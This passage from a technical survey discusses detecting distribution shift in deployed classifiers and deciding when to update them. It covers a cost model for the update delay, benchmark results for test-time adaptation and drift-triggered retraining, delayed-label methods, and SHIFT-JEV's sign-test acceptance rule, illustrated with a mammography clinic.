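Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced Detectron, the disagreement method that raised so many false alarms in the trials by Amoukou and colleagues, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). It was meant to work with a few dozen examples or fewer. The number of examples such a test needs varies greatly with the task. D3M, which also relies on disagreement, did well with 10 tissue slides but poorly with 10 heart patients.

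Label shift is easier to detect, because the monitor can count how often the deployed classifier predicts each class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that if the examples within each class look the same as before, the mix of predictions is a fixed function of the true mix of labels. With two classes, any change in the true mix then changes the mix of predictions, unless the classifier flags examples of both classes at the same rate.

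At Phu Tho General Hospital, 27.9% of chest X-rays were abnormal, compared with 48.4% in the training data. Assume for illustration that the classifier is right about 90% of images in each class. It would then flag 48.7% of images under the old mix and 32.3% under the new one. The divergence between those two rates is 0.055, so CUSUM would need about 167 images to detect the shift at one false alarm per 10,000. With true labels, the divergence would be 0.088 and the delay about 105 images. The classifier's mistakes therefore lengthen the delay by more than half, but the hospital can detect the shift without waiting for diagnoses.

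The classifier's outputs also help detect other kinds of shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several ways of compressing images before testing for a shift, and the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall. But because these outputs respond to several kinds of shift, the cause of an alarm is harder to identify. Either a new scanner or a new mix of patients can change the share of flagged images.

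## When the wait before updating is worth its cost

Waiting for evidence prolongs the model's errors, while updating early risks a poor correction. Which problem matters more depends largely on how long the new conditions last.

### An illustrative cost model

Suppose conditions change and then stay the same for L examples. The software collects d of them, updates the model once and leaves it alone. Compared with a perfectly adapted model, the old one loses a in accuracy on each example during the wait. After the update, the model still falls short by b/d on each of the remaining L − d examples. The expected number of extra errors is

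C(d) = a·d + (b/d)(L − d)

The b/d term suits a small correction such as moving a threshold, because the variance of an average over d examples shrinks as 1/d, and near the best threshold the lost accuracy grows with the square of the distance from it.

The cost is lowest when waiting for one more example costs as much as it saves, which gives

d = √(L·b/a)

This example uses a = 0.15 and b = 0.75, which are illustrative values, not measurements of any system. The model's accuracy is then 15 percentage points lower during the wait, and an update from 100 examples leaves it 0.75 points short of perfect. The best wait is 100 examples if the new conditions last for 2,000 examples, and about 22 if they last for 100. The table shows the expected number of extra errors.

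| Examples before the update | Conditions last 2,000 examples | Conditions last 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 15 |
| 10 | 151 | 8 |
| 22 | 71 | 6 |
| 50 | 37 | 8 |
| 100 | 29 | 15 |
| 200 | 37 | 15 |

A fixed wait of 100, like POEM's action delay, is ideal in the first case but lasts the whole period in the second. The model then makes 15 extra errors, as many as if it had never updated, compared with 6 for a wait of 22. In POEM's tests on the ResNet, it clearly outperformed other methods only when each corruption lasted at least 500 images.

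Updating on fewer than five examples (b/a) would leave the model worse than not updating. Near the best wait, though, the loss changes slowly. In the longer case, halving or doubling the wait raises it by only a quarter. Since the best wait depends on the square root of L, misjudging L by a factor of four also raises the loss by only about a quarter.

If a clinic keeps a scanner for five years, L is 65,000. With the same a and b, the best wait is about 570 images, or just over two weeks.

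The model leaves out later updates, which could correct a poor first one and so favour starting sooner. It also leaves out the delay in detecting a change, which adds to the cost, and false alarms, which lead to updates that have nothing to correct. It doesn't cover repeated changes either. In that case nobody knows L in advance, and a change during the wait mixes old and new conditions in the same sample.

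The most serious omission is collapse. When a model learns from its own predictions, one unbalanced batch can start errors that keep growing, but the b/d term counts a bad update as a fixed loss per example. This is a reason to wait longer or to check the update before it takes effect.

### What fewer updates cost in practice

Most tests of adaptation methods hold back the next batch until the model has finished updating. Alfarra and colleagues (2023) removed this pause in *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, sending batches of 64 ImageNet-C images at a constant speed. While a method was still updating the network, the latest available version classified new batches without learning from them. Tent, for example, could learn from only one batch in three.

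The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruptions, with the model reset before each one. SHOT, a 2020 method, makes individual predictions more confident while keeping the overall mix of predictions varied.

| Method | Stream waits for updates | Stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
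| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |

Tent kept more than four-fifths of its improvement with a third of its updates, and SHOT did slightly better with fewer. When Alfarra and colleagues ran all the corruptions one after another without resetting the models, skipping batches helped both Tent and SHOT, because constant updating had fitted them too closely to the early corruptions.

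The delay in this test comes from computing time, which hardly matters at a clinic that takes nearly two days to collect 64 images. It matters much more for a camera on a moving car, especially if the car has no second copy of the model to run during an update. When the experimenters replaced the missing predictions with random guesses, Tent's error rose to 87.0% and EATA's to 85.3%, so never adapting would have been better.

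Frequent retraining has a stronger case when true labels are available. In *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) compared retraining on every batch with retraining after an ADWIN alarm about the error rate. They also tried using a separate detector for each of several groups of similar examples, and retrained when any detector raised an alarm. They turned three ordinary tables, on incomes, wines and breast tumours, into streams by presenting one group at a time.

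The next table shows average accuracy in per cent for two classifiers that combine many decision trees and for logistic regression, a simpler model. The last column shows how many examples the random forest processed in retraining.

| Retraining | Random forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.4 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 0 |
| On every batch | 80.5 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 12,493 |
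| After one overall alarm | 77.0 | 72.4 | 77.0 | 1,649 |
| After an alarm in any group | 78.6 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 3,933 |

Retraining on every batch gave the highest accuracy for nine of the eleven kinds of classifier. For the random forest, the overall alarm achieved about a third of the possible gain with 13% of the processing, and the group alarms achieved nearly two-thirds with 31%. For XGBoost, however, the group alarms led to lower accuracy than the overall alarm and required more retraining. An operator who has enough labels and computing time would therefore usually do better here by retraining on every batch than by waiting for an alarm.

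Part of that advantage may come from the training data rather than the timing. Retraining on every batch used the latest 1,500 examples, while retraining after an overall alarm used only the current batch. In the wine stream, a batch had about 490 examples, roughly the number that came from one group before the next group began. Retraining after an alarm could therefore fit the model to one group just before the next arrived, while the latest 1,500 examples covered about three groups. Cabrera Martin and colleagues also assume that true labels arrive soon after each batch.

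### Updating when surprise accumulates

A trigger can also use the size of recent errors and gradually forget old ones. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, apply this idea to forecasting, where the true values eventually arrive without anyone having to label them. The software turns each forecast error into a surprise score s and adds it to a leaky total:

uₜ = λuₜ₋₁ + sₜ

By default, λ is 0.97, so the total loses 3% of its value at each step. When u reaches a threshold τ, the software takes one gradient step on a small set of add-on weights and reduces the total. Otherwise the weights stay fixed.

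Suppose the threshold is 2. A single surprise of 1 doesn't trigger an update, and it fades to half its size in 23 steps. A surprise of 0.1 at every step triggers an update after 31 steps. A steady surprise below 0.06 never triggers one, because the leak offsets each new addition before the total reaches 2. The leak keeps isolated errors from triggering updates, but it also hides small, lasting changes.

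If nothing has changed, the scores average zero given the past and none is larger than m in size, the chance that u is at or above the threshold at any given step is at most

exp(−τ²(1 − λ²)/(2m²))

Keeping this bound below 1% requires a threshold of about 12.5m. The bound is much weaker than an anytime-valid guarantee because it applies to each step separately, so at 1% it still allows an average of ten false updates per 1,000 steps.

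On seven artificial streams with changing patterns, the trigger made 52% as many updates as a system that updated at every step. On the six streams that also had results for a model that never updated, the trigger kept 98.9% of the reduction in squared error. It updated more often where forecasting was harder. Soriano and colleagues compared the trigger only with always updating and never updating, so it is unclear how much better it is than updating at every other step.

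Results on real exchange rates support a more cautious conclusion. For forecasts 720 steps ahead, updating at every step gave a squared error 1.8% higher than using the trigger, which updated the model at only 9% of steps. But a model that was never updated did just as well as the one with the trigger, so the trigger helped by avoiding harmful updates rather than by making useful ones.

Soriano and colleagues set the threshold using data from before deployment, and they warn that it can become outdated. The trigger may fire too often if the deployed system receives noisier data than the threshold was set on, or too late if the new data is less noisy. They suggest recalibrating the threshold, perhaps daily, weekly or after a detected change. This should take far fewer resources than retraining the model, but they say the right schedule still needs study.

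### When the labels arrive late

Error-based triggers and retraining both depend on labels, and labels for post-shift examples can arrive long after the shift. Wang and You (2026), in *DT-GOL*, call the time between the shift and the first of these labels the "blind adaptation zone". Labels that arrive during this time belong to examples from before the shift, so a model that keeps learning from them may learn a rule that no longer holds.

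In a screening programme that waits three years for follow-up results, the zone would last for 39,000 images. With a at 0.15, the model would make 5,850 extra errors before the first new labels arrived. No choice of d can reduce that number. The clinic would probably have changed its scanner software again by then. The clinic would need faster labels, such as radiologists' readings, or an update that doesn't use labels.

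DT-GOL uses guessed labels during the delay but updates its permanent model only on true labels. For each new prediction, it makes a temporary copy of this model and adjusts the copy using guessed labels for recent examples. These guesses are probabilities based partly on the labels of similar examples. DT-GOL combines the two models' predictions and then discards the copy, so wrong guesses cannot accumulate.

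Wang and You tested this on an artificial stream with a known change. DT-GOL averaged 63.9% accuracy in the blind zone, the same as OVFM, an older method that doesn't treat late labels differently. But DT-GOL's accuracy fell by at most 12.7 percentage points from its level before the change, while OVFM's fell by up to 21.3. A third method, MDISF, fell by only 8.9 points but averaged 55.0%. The guessed labels therefore made accuracy steadier than with OVFM, the best older method, but no higher on average.

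In tests on real data, removing the guessed labels lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2%, and replacing the two learners with one lowered it by 5.4%. So separating guessed labels from true labels seems to matter at least as much as having the guessed labels.

IWMS, another method built for late labels, had a higher error than the classical online learner FOBOS on most datasets. Wang and You conclude that adapting blindly can be worse than waiting for the true labels. The evidence is mixed, though, because IWMS had less than half of FOBOS's error on two breast-cancer datasets.

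### Testing the update instead of the shift

The triggers described so far respond to evidence of a shift or of lost accuracy. But even when a model has become less accurate, the proposed update may be no better. An alternative is to train a candidate model and compare it with the current one before using it. PORTAL similarly uses a few labels to choose between ready-made predictions for each batch.

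Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, apply this test to language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. When labelled examples from new conditions arrive, the software follows these steps:

1. It trains a candidate on 300 of the new examples, mixed with stored examples from earlier conditions. It also considers a half-trained version.
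2. It compares each candidate with the current model on 80 new labelled examples that it did not use for training.
3. It accepts a candidate only if a one-sided sign test gives a p-value below 0.10 and accuracy on examples from earlier conditions falls by no more than 5 percentage points.
4. If both candidates pass, it deploys the one with the better combined accuracy on old and new conditions. If neither passes, it restores the current model.

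Training stops halfway if the software has detected no shift and the half-trained candidate corrects no more errors than it introduces.

The sign test uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better, each of these is like a fair coin toss. Suppose the candidate wins 10 and loses 4. A fair coin would do at least that well 9% of the time, so the p-value is 9% and the candidate passes. If it instead wins 12 and loses 6, the gain is the same, 6 of the 80 examples or 7.5 percentage points, but the p-value is 12% and the candidate fails.

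Saeed and colleagues tested the rule on models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, in three runs each. The table gives the range of gains in percentage points on the 80 examples, and the number of runs in which the software accepted the update.

| New data | Gain, small model | Accepted | Gain, larger model | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' questions | 18.8 to 32.5 | 3 of 3 | 10.0 to 12.5 | 3 of 3 |
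| No change | −3.8 to 0.0 | 0 of 3 | −2.5 to 1.2 | 0 of 3 |
| Financial news | 11.2 to 15.0 | 3 of 3 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Requests that often fit no listed topic | 17.5 to 26.2 | 3 of 3 | 7.5 to 10.0 | 3 of 3 |

The small model finished with an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five methods that accepted every update. Most of that lead came from the way SHIFT-JEV trains its candidates. A version that kept the training method but accepted every update still reached 69.3%.

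Choosing the right test mattered more. An earlier version of SHIFT-JEV updated only if it detected a shift in the inputs or a fall in accuracy. It never adapted to the requests in the last row because the model was doing no worse on them than before, although an update could have made it much better. Accuracy with that version averaged 65.9%.

The rule was too strict for the larger model. It rejected the financial-news update in every run, and the model finished at 79.9%, slightly below the 80.3% to 81.2% of the methods that always updated. A test on 80 examples cannot reliably confirm a small gain. Suppose an updated model corrects the current model's errors on 15% of examples and introduces new ones on 10%. It would pass only a little over a quarter of the time with 80 examples, and would need about 500 for an 80% chance of passing.

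The rule can also accept an update that should be rejected. The sign test gives each candidate up to a 10% chance of passing when it doesn't help, so with two candidates the chance that at least one passes this way could approach 20% per update. The check on earlier conditions is coarse, because each stage sets aside only 20 examples for it, so one extra error lowers accuracy by 5 points.

One experiment with the small model suggests rough, realistic values for the cost model. On the bank customers' questions, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.8% after training on 150 labelled examples and to 46.8% after 300. If the remaining shortfall shrinks as b/d, these results imply an eventual accuracy of about 54%, with a near 0.36 and b near 21. If conditions lasted for 2,000 labelled examples, the best wait would then be about 340, more than three times the wait in the first illustration. These estimates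 are fitted to two results from a single run, so they indicate only the scale. With 75 training examples, the update failed the test and the software restored the old model.

Each stage used 560 labels: 300 for training, 80 for the comparison, 20 for checking earlier conditions and 160 for deciding when the updated model should decline to answer. The mammography clinic would collect that many images in a little over two weeks, but if radiologists labelled only 16 a week, they would need 35 weeks to label them all.

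Sending uncertain cases to people makes such a wait less harmful. SHIFT-JEV declines to answer when its estimated risk of error is too high, and after an alarm it can switch to a stricter limit. On exam questions from many subjects, a version of the small model with a single fixed limit answered 18.2% after the shift and got 27.3% of those wrong, while SHIFT-JEV answered 9.2% and got 9.9% of those wrong. In the first illustration, if handing cases to people cut the loss during the wait from 15 points to 5, the best wait would rise from 100 examples to about 170, provided the people had time for the extra cases.
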